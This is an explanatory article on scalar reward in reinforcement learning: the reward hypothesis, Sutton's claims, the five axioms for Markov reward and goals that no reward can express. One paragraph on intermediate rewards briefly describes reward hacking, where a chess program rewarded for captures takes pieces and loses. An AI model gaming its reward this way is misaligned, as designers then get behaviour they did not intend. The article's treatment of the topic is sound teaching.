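# Scalar Reward as the Basis of Learning in AI: The Reward Hypothesis, "Reward Is Enough", and Numbers Against Words as Feedback

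## What a scalar reward is, and three claims made for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program receives a number, called the reward, after each action or at the end of an attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to increase the total future reward. The reward is a scalar, meaning a single quantity rather than a list of quantities or a sentence. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, programs that control robots and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots.

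Some researchers make strong claims for this single number. One is that any goal can be stated as maximising a reward. Another is that maximising reward is enough to produce general intelligence. A third, which matters most for language models, is that a number is a better signal to learn from than feedback in words. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has endorsed the first two, which is partly why people treat them as one.

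### Agent, environment and return

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, describes every task as a loop between an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, which may involve chance. Learning means improving this policy.

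Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. The machinery that computes the reward is also part of the environment, even when it is inside the robot, because the reward defines the task.

One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or go back to its charger. It earns 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The designer chose −3, judging that one rescue is as bad as three cans are good. If the penalty were −30, the best policy might never search on a low battery. Any reward that covers more than one concern sets their relative weights in this way, whether or not anybody gave them much thought.

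The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over time, and this can mean giving up reward now for more of it later. For a task that ends, such as a game, a plain sum will do. In a task that never ends, a reward of 1 at every step would add up to infinity. The usual remedy is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, written γ, by which each step of delay multiplies the worth of what follows:

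G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose the rewards are 0, 0 and 10, and γ is 0.9. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. It can also be calculated backwards, because the return at any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step. Just before the last reward, the return is 10; one step earlier, it is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9; at the start, it is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Many learning algorithms rely on this relation to estimate the value of one situation from their estimate for the next.

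The discount factor, γ, is part of the goal, because changing it can change the best policy even when the rewards stay the same. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops. The left loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. The left loop is better when γ is 0, the two tie at 0.5, and the right loop is better at 0.9, since a reward of 2 one step away is then worth 1.8 at the moment of choice.

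The mathematical model behind this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each pair of state and action, the probabilities of each next state and reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. A single frame of a video game does not meet this requirement, because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *Markov Decision Processes* (Bochman, 2022), a student's notes on an online course, describes how researchers fixed this for Atari games by using the last four screens as the state.

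A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, not on the rest of the history (the full sequence of observations and actions so far). One point per can is a Markov reward, but if the robot earns a point only for a can of a brand it has not yet brought in, the reward is Markov only if the state includes a list of the brands collected. Some of the disputes about what rewards can express depend on whether the reward has to be Markov.

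### The reward hypothesis and its origin

The first claim is the reward hypothesis. Sutton and Barto state it as a claim about "all" that people mean by "goals and purposes". Any goal, they write, can be "well thought of" as the aim of making a "cumulative sum" of rewards as large as possible on average, where each reward is a single number that the agent receives. The "cumulative sum" is the return, and the average covers whatever chance is involved. "Well thought of" is the loosest phrase in the definition, since it sets no standard for how well the reward has to fit the goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues replace that phrase with a formal condition and work out which goals meet it.

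The sentence goes back to a page on Sutton's website. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates it to 2004, and Interconnects' *Reward is not enough* reproduces it from Sutton's site in words that differ from the textbook's only by a "the" and a "called". But in the notes to their chapter, Sutton and Barto write that Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, suggested the hypothesis to them in a personal communication. The lecture slides in McGill University's *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) cite both men, Sutton for 2004 and Littman for a 2017 lecture, and Bowling and colleagues also attribute the sentence to both. Parts of the idea are older. *Reinforcement-Learning Model*, a section of a 1996 survey that Littman co-wrote, describes an agent that receives a "scalar reinforcement signal" and should act to increase its long-run sum. The later sentence added the word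 "all", which turned a description of how one kind of program works into a thesis about goals in general.

Sutton and Barto support the thesis with examples. For a robot learning to walk, researchers have made the reward proportional to its forward motion. For a maze, the reward is often −1 for every step before the exit, so that the quickest way out scores best. For chess, it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. They grant that the approach "might at first appear limiting" but say it has proved flexible in practice. These examples are decent evidence that a reward can express many goals, but they cannot show that it can express all of them. Sutton and Barto also acknowledge that the wider framework of states, actions and rewards "may not be sufficient to represent all decision-learning problems usefully".

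Littman also has doubts about the hypothesis. According to Bochman's account of his lecture, he introduced it by adapting a proverb. Giving a man a fish is like ordinary programming, teaching him to fish is like training a program on worked examples, and reinforcement learning is like giving him a need for fish and leaving the rest to him. Littman then listed difficulties, including that an expected sum does not capture aversion to risk and that people do not admire the single-minded pursuit of one goal in each other. Even a simple goal, such as reaching a destination, can be rewarded in more than one way. A designer can give a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before it, but then the agent has no reason to hurry unless there is discounting. The designer can instead give a reward of -1 for every step, but this causes trouble if the agent might get stuck and never arrive.

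Reward in this sense is not pleasure. Taha, reporting a 2023 public discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training in order to succeed later. The field now accepts the hypothesis almost without question, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas.

### Language models as agents

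A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, uses those probabilities to pick one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model is continuing, which consists of the user's prompt, including anything pasted into it, and the tokens produced so far.

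When reinforcement learning is applied to a language model, the model is the agent, each token is an action, and the policy is the model's distribution over the next token. The reward often comes only once, after the whole answer. It can be a score from a person or another model. It can also come from a mechanical check, such as running a program against unit tests or comparing a result with a known answer, and is then called a verifiable reward.

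Without a reward, a model of this kind has learned to predict what people write. Sutton thinks that is a poor foundation. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he objected that the language-model framework contains no definition of knowledge and asked, "What makes an action a good action to take?" A reward at least provides a standard for judging actions, though a poorly chosen reward makes it a poor standard.

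Feedback can improve a language model's output in two ways. A training algorithm can use it to change the weights, which affects everything the model does afterwards, for every user. Or someone can put it into the prompt and let the model try again, but this leaves the weights unchanged, and the improvement is gone once the text is no longer in the context. A score can be used either way, because an algorithm can compute with it and a prompt can contain it as text. A written critique can go into a prompt as it is, but someone has to convert it into a quantity or into examples for the model to imitate before it can change the weights. Any comparison of numbers with words therefore depends on which route the feedback takes.

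### Why the three claims come apart

The reward hypothesis is about what reward can express. It involves no learning algorithm, so it could be true even if no machine ever learned anything. The second claim, the reward-is-enough hypothesis, is about what the pursuit of reward produces. *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, proposes that a single generic objective is enough to drive most if not all of the abilities that researchers study as intelligence. Abel and Herrmann (2025) present the two as separate hypotheses in *Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture.

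A definition of intelligence connects them. In an interview with AIhub, Sutton called intelligence "just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". If all goals are rewards, then intelligence in this sense is the ability to obtain reward. But an agent set to maximise some reward will not necessarily become intelligent. That depends on whether the environment requires intelligence and whether the learning algorithm can find it. For example, the reward for chess captures the goal of chess perfectly, but nobody expects an agent to learn French by mastering chess. Conversely, even if someone proved that a certain goal fits no scalar reward, an agent could still become highly intelligent by pursuing a different goal that does fit one.

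The claim that agents learn better from numbers than from words is about speed and reliability. It could be false even if the other two claims are true, if agents can eventually learn what they need from reward but would learn it sooner from words.

A reward can define a goal completely and still give a learner little help in reaching it. Suppose a tutor marks only the final answer to a ten-step problem, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each step can be done in four ways, only one of which is correct, and the final answer is right only if all ten steps are. The mark fully defines the goal, because a pupil who maximises it solves the problem. But there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways through the ten steps, and each 0 rules out just one of them. A pupil who guesses blindly and never repeats a guess will need about 524,000 attempts on average. The difficulty is credit assignment, which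 means working out which of many actions caused a good or bad result. Zhang and Gummaluru (2023), in *k-means, Reinforcement Learning*, sort the kinds of machine learning by how much information each provides about the desired behaviour. In supervised learning the learner sees the right answers, whereas in reinforcement learning it sees an evaluation of what it has already done.

If the tutor marks every step, the feedback is still only ones and zeros, but the blind pupil needs at most four attempts, because three wrong tries at a step leave only one option. Numbers can therefore show where the pupil went wrong, which is a good part of what people like about written comments, provided somebody can mark the steps. A written comment can also explain what to do instead, which might reduce the number of attempts to two. It helps only if the tutor's diagnosis is correct and the pupil can understand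 it.

Rewarding intermediate steps can change the goal. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might find a way to take them and lose the game. Obtaining a high reward in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking. Abel and Herrmann's lecture covers a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that shows how a designer can add rewards as hints without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and makes the bonus for each move equal to γ times the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. If the end state has potential 0, the bonuses over a complete attempt cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Bonuses of any other form can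 change which policy is best. Two reward signals can therefore define the same goal even when one is much easier to learn from.

How much a pupil learns from a mark depends as much on the pupil's skill as on how the tutor marks. A pupil who gets each of the ten steps right 90% of the time will solve the whole problem on about 35% of attempts, since 0.9¹⁰ is roughly 0.35. A tutor who marks only the final answer, though useless to a beginner, gives this pupil a steady mix of ones and zeros to learn from.

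## When a goal can be written as a reward: the axioms

Nobody can prove or refute the reward hypothesis until phrases such as "goals and purposes" have exact meanings. Bowling and colleagues define these phrases and identify five conditions, known as axioms. A goal has a matching Markov reward if and only if it satisfies all five. Four of the axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the fifth, which is new, concerns time.

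### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of histories. A history is a sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and the action the agent takes after it. In the ranking, one of any two histories is better, or they are equally good. Because chance affects what happens, the ranking must also cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The designer of the can-collecting robot might have to rank a guaranteed three cans against a 70% chance of five cans and a 30% chance of a flat battery. The ranking is defined without reference to the environment. The designer can prefer five cans to three without knowing the layout of the office, which only affects which histories can occur and how likely they are.

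For each number of steps, a policy in a given environment produces a lottery over histories of that length. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, its lottery always ranks at least as high. This definition covers tasks with a deadline and tasks that never end, but it leaves some pairs of policies unranked. Suppose rewards are not discounted, and one policy earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while another earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Their running totals are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 1, 1, 3, 3, 5. The lead changes at every step, so neither policy counts as at least as good as the other.

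On the other side of the comparison are the rewards. A reward function gives each transition t a number r(t). A discount function gives it a second number, γ(t), between 0 and 1, which multiplies the worth of everything after t. The discount factor was a single constant in the earlier examples, but here it can differ from one transition to another. The return from three transitions is then

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

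If γ(t) is a constant below 1, rewards are discounted in the ordinary way. If it is always 1, they are simply added up. If it is 0 at the last move of a game, nothing after that move counts towards the game's total.

The precise form of the hypothesis is that, for every preference relation, some reward function and discount function together rank all policies in the same order as the preferences do. This agreement in order formally replaces the phrase "well thought of".

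### The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern

Bowling and colleagues explain the older axioms with food. Suppose that someone likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate.

Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, she either prefers one or is equally happy with both. Transitivity means that if she prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, she also prefers an apple to chocolate. If she preferred chocolate to an apple instead, she would keep paying small fees to swap each food for one she preferred, without ever being satisfied.

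Independence is about lotteries that share a part. Suppose one coin gives her an apple on heads, another gives her a banana on heads, and both give her chocolate on tails. The coins may be biased, but both have the same bias. Since she prefers apples to bananas, she must prefer the apple coin, whatever the bias is. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend this by imagining that the coin has already landed but is still covered. If it shows tails, her choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, she does better with the apple coin. However, according to Bowling and colleagues, economists at first found the axiom implausible, and it made them sceptical of the whole theory.

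Continuity means there is always some probability at which she is indifferent between getting a banana for sure and a lottery that gives an apple with that probability and chocolate otherwise. Suppose that probability is 70%.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh turn break-even points into a numerical scale. They give the best outcome a utility of 1, the worst a utility of 0, and every outcome in between its break-even probability. The apple has a utility of 1, the banana 0.7 and the chocolate 0. Independence extends the scale to lotteries, such as a 50% chance of a banana and a 50% chance of chocolate. She can replace the banana with the lottery she likes equally well, a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate. That leaves a 35% chance of an apple and a 65% chance of chocolate, so the original lottery has a utility of 0.35, which is also the average of 0.7 and 0.

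Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u under which better lotteries have higher utility and a lottery's utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales. Multiplying every utility by 20 and adding 10 turns 1, 0.7 and 0 into 30, 24 and 10, which describe the same preferences. For this reason, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole set of rewards represents.

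### A reward that depends on the whole history

These four axioms are already enough for a reward of a kind. If the outcomes are histories, the theorem gives every history h a utility u(h), and the reward for a transition t that follows h can be the amount by which it raises the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h then t) − u(h).

If the utility of the empty history is 0, then over three transitions the agent receives the utility of the first step, the rise from one step to two, and the rise from two steps to three. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the utility of the full history. An agent that maximises the expected sum of these rewards therefore acts exactly in line with the preferences.

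But this reward needs a separate entry for every possible history. With only two possible transitions, there are 2,097,150 histories of between 1 and 20 steps, and each has its own value of r(t; h). An agent that has learned the reward for waiting after one history knows nothing about the reward for waiting after another. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. They therefore accept that the hypothesis holds "trivially" in this form and ask when a Markov reward is sufficient.

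Language models are a partial exception. Their context already holds the history, so a grader who reads a whole answer can give a reward that depends on every earlier token. But the model still has to learn from answers it will probably never produce again word for word.

### The fifth axiom and the Markov Reward Theorem

A Markov reward for a transition t has to be the same number whatever comes before or after t. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is the condition on preferences that makes this possible. Let A and B be two lotteries over possible futures, and write t·A for t followed by A. The axiom requires that putting t before both A and B multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t), a factor that may depend on t but not on A or B.

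A "gap" sounds like something that needs utilities, but Bowling and colleagues express it with preferences alone. If A beats B by exactly as much as C beats D, then an even chance of A or D is as good as an even chance of B or C, because the larger of each pair makes up for the smaller. Uneven chances can express a gap that is some multiple of another. In that form the axiom reads

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A,

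where the fractions are probabilities and ~ means "is as good as". When γ(t) is 1, all the fractions are one half. The agent then faces an even chance of A or B, one of which will start with an extra step t, and it must not care which. This has to hold even when A is wonderful, B is dreadful and the extra step delays whichever of them it precedes.

The derivation of the reward takes a few lines. Two lotteries that are equally good have the same utility, and the utility of a lottery is a weighted average. Taking utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1+γ(t) gives

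u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A),

and moving terms across gives

u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B).

The left side does not mention B and the right side does not mention A, yet they are equal for every choice of A and B. Both must therefore equal a quantity that depends on t alone. Call it r(t). Then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

If A is the empty history, whose utility is 0, then r(t) is the utility of t on its own. Applying the equation repeatedly to the transitions in A gives the earlier discounted sum, term by term. Conversely, any utility of this form satisfies the equation. This gives the Markov Reward Theorem, which states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward function and discount function represent them. The preferences determine the rewards up to a choice of units. They also determine the discounting, which engineers often choose for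 convenience.

Suppose that the robot has two transitions, fetching a can and waiting for a while, and that its designer makes the following judgements.

| History | The designer's judgement | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sets the zero of the scale | 0 |
| Fetch | Sets the unit of the scale | 10 |
| Wait | Nothing is as good as a 20% chance of "fetch" and an 80% chance of "wait" | −2.5 |
| Wait, fetch | As good as a 65% chance of "fetch" and a 35% chance of nothing | 6.5 |
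| Fetch, fetch | "Fetch" is as good as a two-thirds chance of "fetch, fetch" and a one-third chance of nothing | 15 |

The rewards are the utilities of the single transitions, 10 for fetching and −2.5 for waiting. The discounts follow from the longer histories. For waiting, 6.5 = −2.5 + γ × 10, so γ is 0.9. For fetching, 15 = 10 + γ × 10, so γ is 0.5. The lower discount for fetching would make sense if fetching a can took much longer than waiting once, because everything after it would come later.

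These four numbers determine the utility of every other history, however long. "Fetch, wait" must be worth 10 + 0.5 × (−2.5) = 8.75, and "wait, fetch, fetch" must be worth −2.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 11. But the designer may dislike seeing the robot stop just after a success and value "fetch, wait" at only 3. The discount for fetching would then have to be 2.8 to fit that judgement and 0.5 to fit her earlier one, so no Markov reward represents her preferences over these two transitions. She can often fix this by including in the observation whether the robot has just fetched a can, which makes waiting after a fetch a different transition from waiting at the start.

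Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds the rewards and discounts from preferences known to satisfy the axioms. It ranks each transition alone and each transition repeated once, and finds the break-even probabilities by trial. The work grows with the number of transitions rather than the number of histories. However, the algorithm requires someone to answer questions about exact probabilities, and few people could say whether their break-even point is 65% or 60%.

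### The agent's goals and the designer's goals

So far the preferences have been about what the agent itself observes and does. Bowling and colleagues call these subjective goals. The agent can compute its own reward from its latest observation and action, so nobody else has to supply it.

The goal usually belongs to a designer, who may see things the agent cannot. A person training a cleaning robot can see that it has knocked over a vase behind it, while the robot's camera shows a clean floor. Bowling and colleagues call the designer's goals objective goals, and they apply the same theorem to the designer's stream of observations instead of the agent's. If the designer's preferences over those observations satisfy the five axioms, a suitable reward exists. That reward can depend on facts the agent cannot observe, so the agent may receive a low reward without being able to see why.

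The designer also has to tell the agent the discounts. She could send a reward and a discount at each step, but then the signal would no longer be a single scalar. Bowling and colleagues instead have her multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts before sending it. In the example above, waiting first brings −2.5, waiting after one fetch brings −1.25, and waiting after two brings −0.625. The agent can then maximise a plain sum. But the number it receives for waiting now depends on what it did before, so the reward is Markov only before the designer discounts it.

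### Earlier results on discounting and memory

Martha White introduced the varying discount in 2017 as a practical way to specify different kinds of task in one format. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that rational preferences can require it. In his example, an agent walks along the side of a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one path at a time but cannot climb back up.

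These values look rational, but a model with one state for each path and a fixed discount factor cannot reproduce them together with the values Pitis gives to routes that include a jump. On each upper path, the value of jumping now and the value of jumping one step later together determine the reward for a single step. With γ at 0.9, those rewards make the high path worth −30 and the middle path worth −20. Both values are wrong, and they rank the middle path above the high path when it should be below. Pitis shows that no other fixed discount factor below 1 works either.

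Pitis starts from seven axioms. Four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and the other three concern planning:

- The agent is indifferent between two plans that lead to exactly the same events.
- Its ranking of plans does not change once it has taken the action they share.
- Following a policy for more and more steps before switching to another comes ever closer in value to following it forever.

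From these he derives nearly the same equation as Bowling and colleagues. The value of an action is a reward plus a discount times the expected value of what follows, where the reward and the discount both depend on the state and the action. His discount can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run, whereas Bowling and colleagues cap theirs at 1.

Pitis also found that a fixed discount factor is enough if only the best policy matters. For any set of preferences that satisfies his axioms and has a best policy, and for any γ below 1, he constructs a reward under which that policy is still the best and has the correct value. But the reward can misorder all the other policies, as it does in the cliff example. Real agents seldom find the best policy, so such a reward could lead a learner from a mediocre policy to a worse one while its return goes up.

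Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar equation from a single extra axiom, memorylessness, which means that if one future is better than another, it is still better after any shared past. They show that describing preferences with this property takes two numbers for each transition, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. In a meal, for example, a rich starter might be worth 2 and a salad 1, while steak is worth 10 and stew 5. The rich starter spoils the appetite, so its multiplier is 0.1, and the salad's is 1. Steak is better than stew after either starter, as memorylessness requires. But the rich starter with steak comes to 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, which is less than the 1 + 5 = 6 for the salad with stew, even though the rich starter and the steak are each worth more on their own.

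A plain sum of rewards can never behave like this. To obtain one, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity, under which changing the shared past makes no difference even when each future is only one possible result of a larger lottery. They call additivity "somewhat difficult to interpret", but one consequence is easier to understand. When parts of a plan are still open, the agent can optimise each part separately and ignore the parts already fixed. An even stricter axiom applies when only the final state matters, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in diving or gymnastics. The utility of a history is then the potential of its last state minus the potential of its first. Without discounting, the bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell showed to be harmless have the same form.

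Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to additivity when γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness when γ(t) may be any number from 0 upwards. The second equivalence needs a small correction at 0, because a transition with a discount of 0 makes all futures equally good, whereas the 2022 form of memorylessness requires a better future to remain better. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, fix this by letting some events be terminal, so that nothing after them counts.

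### In what sense the hypothesis is settled

Bowling and colleagues describe the result of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, on the slides for their talk, as specifying the requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They state in the abstract that they will not offer a "simple affirmation or refutation". Even so, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the hypothesis as "axiomatically settled" and takes the five axioms as its starting point.

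The formal version of the hypothesis is false if taken literally, because it covers every preference relation, and no reward can express a circular preference among three foods. The theorem is useful because it shows exactly which preferences a reward can express. Anyone who still wants to defend the claim that all goals can be written as rewards has to argue that the other preferences are not really goals.

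Which goals can be written as a reward depends on how one reads Sutton's sentence, especially on what counts as a "cumulative sum". Bowling and colleagues allow a discount that varies by transition. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do not, and conclude that for memoryless preferences a cumulative reward "may not be enough" without a second signal for the multiplier. The robot designer's preferences, with discounts of 0.5 and 0.9, therefore support the hypothesis on the first reading and count against it on the second, although the two papers agree on the mathematics. The second, stricter reading is closer to Sutton's words, which mention one received signal and no multipliers. But most of the field would regard it as too narrow, because it would also exclude ordinary discounting unless discounting is treated as a chance that the task ends at each step.

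Going from ranking histories to ranking policies involves a similar choice. Bowling and colleagues use a rule of eventual and lasting superiority, which Abel and Ho call natural but "just one choice". Abel co-wrote both papers, so this description is a fair guide to how firmly Bowling and colleagues meant the assumption.

The hypothesis is much easier to satisfy if a goal is defined more weakly, as one desired policy that picks a definite action in each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward of 1 for the desired action and −1 for any other always expresses such a goal. The hypothesis is then true but nearly trivial, because the designer has to know the right action in every state before she can write the reward. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour on similar grounds, because intelligence would then involve only carrying out instructions.

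An agent may still be able to pursue a goal that no reward matches. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that, in tasks of fixed length, some consistent rankings have a best policy even though no expected reward can express them. An agent could in principle find that policy by comparing lotteries directly.

### Whether human irrationality refutes the hypothesis

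Decades of experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others have shown that people systematically break the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If human goals are the standard example of goals, this seems to refute the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. A chess player who blunders away her queen still wanted to win. The blunder is evidence about her skill, and a reward of 1 for winning still describes her goal.

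The answer works for blunders but is less convincing for preferences that reverse over time, which Bowling and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Someone might prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but when the hundredth day arrives, prefer $100 at once to $110 a day later. This cannot happen with a constant discount factor γ, because the comparison is always between 100 and 110γ. It can happen under hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first days of delay and slowly after that. If each amount is divided by one plus the delay in days, the $110 is worth about 1.08 in advance and the $100 about 0.99, but on the hundredth day they are worth 55 and 100. Bowling and colleagues note that their results do not specifically address hyperbolic discounting.

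Both choices compare the same two complete histories, one ending with $100 on day 100 and the other with $110 on day 101. No single ranking can put them in both orders. If goals are distinct from behaviour, one of the two choices must be a mistake. The axioms can't determine which, because they fit a patient person who gives in on the day as well as an impatient one who misjudged how she would feel. An engineer building a machine to serve this person would have to decide for herself what the goal was before writing any reward.

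Much of the psychological evidence also consists of people's stated preferences between two gambles, the same kind of evidence from which the theorem builds a utility function. If we take these answers as evidence of people's goals when they fit the axioms but only as mistakes when they don't, no experiment on people could ever count against the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues write that their result holds "under the presumption that all goals and purposes can be rationally expressed", so separating goals from behaviour shows that the hypothesis is compatible with the experiments, not that it is true of people. Similarly, Pitis cites a review that found "little empirical support" for discounted utility as a description of human behaviour, but replies that we should expect creatures with limited minds to violate rationality. He aims to describe how an agent ought to choose.

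Some people break an axiom on purpose and stand by their choice even after hearing the axiom explained. A person may refuse to put justice and happiness on one scale. Or she may prefer a sure prize to a gamble on a bigger one, yet choose the gamble once the chances of winning either prize are cut in the same proportion, which breaks the independence axiom. Abel and colleagues treat such cases as possible limits of reward and advise designers to ask, each time they write a reward, whether the goal obeys the axioms. Calling the person irrational does not help here, because she is describing what she wants, not failing to get it.

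## Goals that a single reward cannot express

Researchers have found many goals that no Markov reward can express, including ordinary instructions such as "ring the doorbell once" and "stay within budget". If a goal violates only temporal γ-indifference, the axiom about time, a designer can usually make it expressible by giving the agent some memory. Memory does not help if the goal violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, because even a reward that depends on the whole history must satisfy them.

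### Goals that need memory

Suppose a delivery robot has two time steps at a door and can ring or wait at each. Its owner wants exactly one ring, so the robot should ring at the second step only if it waited at the first. But a Markov reward gives the same amount for ringing whatever came before. If ringing earns a higher reward than waiting, the robot rings twice, and if waiting earns a higher reward, it never rings. A discount that varies by transition does not help, because it can shrink the difference in value between two futures but cannot reverse it.

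The designer can fix this by adding to the state a record of whether the robot has rung, a technique called state augmentation. Ringing for the first time and ringing again are then different transitions, so the designer can assign a reward of 1 to the first and −1 to the second. The total reward is 1 if the robot rings once, no matter when, and 0 if it never rings or rings twice.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied such failures systematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants from a learning agent, Bob, and has to convey it through a reward. Her task can take the form of a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of histories. For each form, they prove that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

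In one example, Bob alternates between a left state and a right state and can take the same two actions in each. Alice accepts only the two policies that take opposite actions in the two states. If Bob starts on the left and a visit after n steps counts as 0.9ⁿ, he makes about 5.26 discounted visits to the left state and 4.74 to the right. His return is therefore 5.26 times the reward for his action on the left plus 4.74 times the reward for his action on the right. The two acceptable policies together use each of the four combinations of state and action once, and so do the two unacceptable policies. The two pairs therefore have the same total return, so no reward can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

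Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the fifth axiom, because the better action on the right depends on what Bob did on the left. As with the doorbell, adding information to the state solves the problem. This also works for another of Alice's tasks, "always move in the same direction" on a grid. No Markov reward expresses that task if the state contains only Bob's position, but one does if the state also contains his last move.

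Some goals that a reward cannot express become expressible if the acceptable policies need not be equally good. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and Alice accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. No reward makes the three acceptable policies equal to each other and better than the fourth, but giving the second action a lower reward than the first makes all three better than the fourth.

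Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. A policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by discounted visits, so Alice's requirements become linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards. All acceptable policies must have the same return, and that return must exceed, by at least a margin ε, the return of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. The algorithm can ignore the other policies because, in a Markov decision process, a policy that no single change of action can improve is already the best. It uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above 0, it returns the rewards. Otherwise it reports that none exist, as it does for the opposite-actions task, where the largest ε is 0.

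They tried the algorithm on a small grid with a goal square and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepted only two policies, both very cautious. Agents trained on the algorithm's reward quickly learned one of them, whereas agents trained on the usual reward, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, settled on slightly different behaviour. A reward that looks natural can therefore express a goal slightly different from the intended one.

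In another test, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in tiny environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore also occur outside contrived cases. But people do not choose goals at random, so the test does not measure how often a real designer would choose a goal with no matching reward.

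A reward machine is a more organised form of memory, a small automaton that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached and gives different rewards at each stage. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar two-state loop to show that reward machines can express an ordering of policies that Markov rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually" and "never", can also express that ordering. However, in a deterministic environment, a formula in this logic can only divide deterministic policies into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so it cannot rank three such policies from best to worst, as an ordinary reward easily can.

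State augmentation, which adds records of past events to the state, is practical only when a goal depends on a few facts about the past. Each yes-or-no record doubles the number of states, so ten records multiply it by 1,024. If a designer recorded everything, the reward would depend on the agent's whole history, and the agent could hardly learn from it.

### Goals about what could have happened

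Another of Alice's tasks is impossible to express as a reward, even with perfect memory. In this environment, Bob never reaches the right state if he takes action 2 in the left state. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. But a policy that takes action 2 in both states gives Bob the same experience, so the two policies always earn the same reward.

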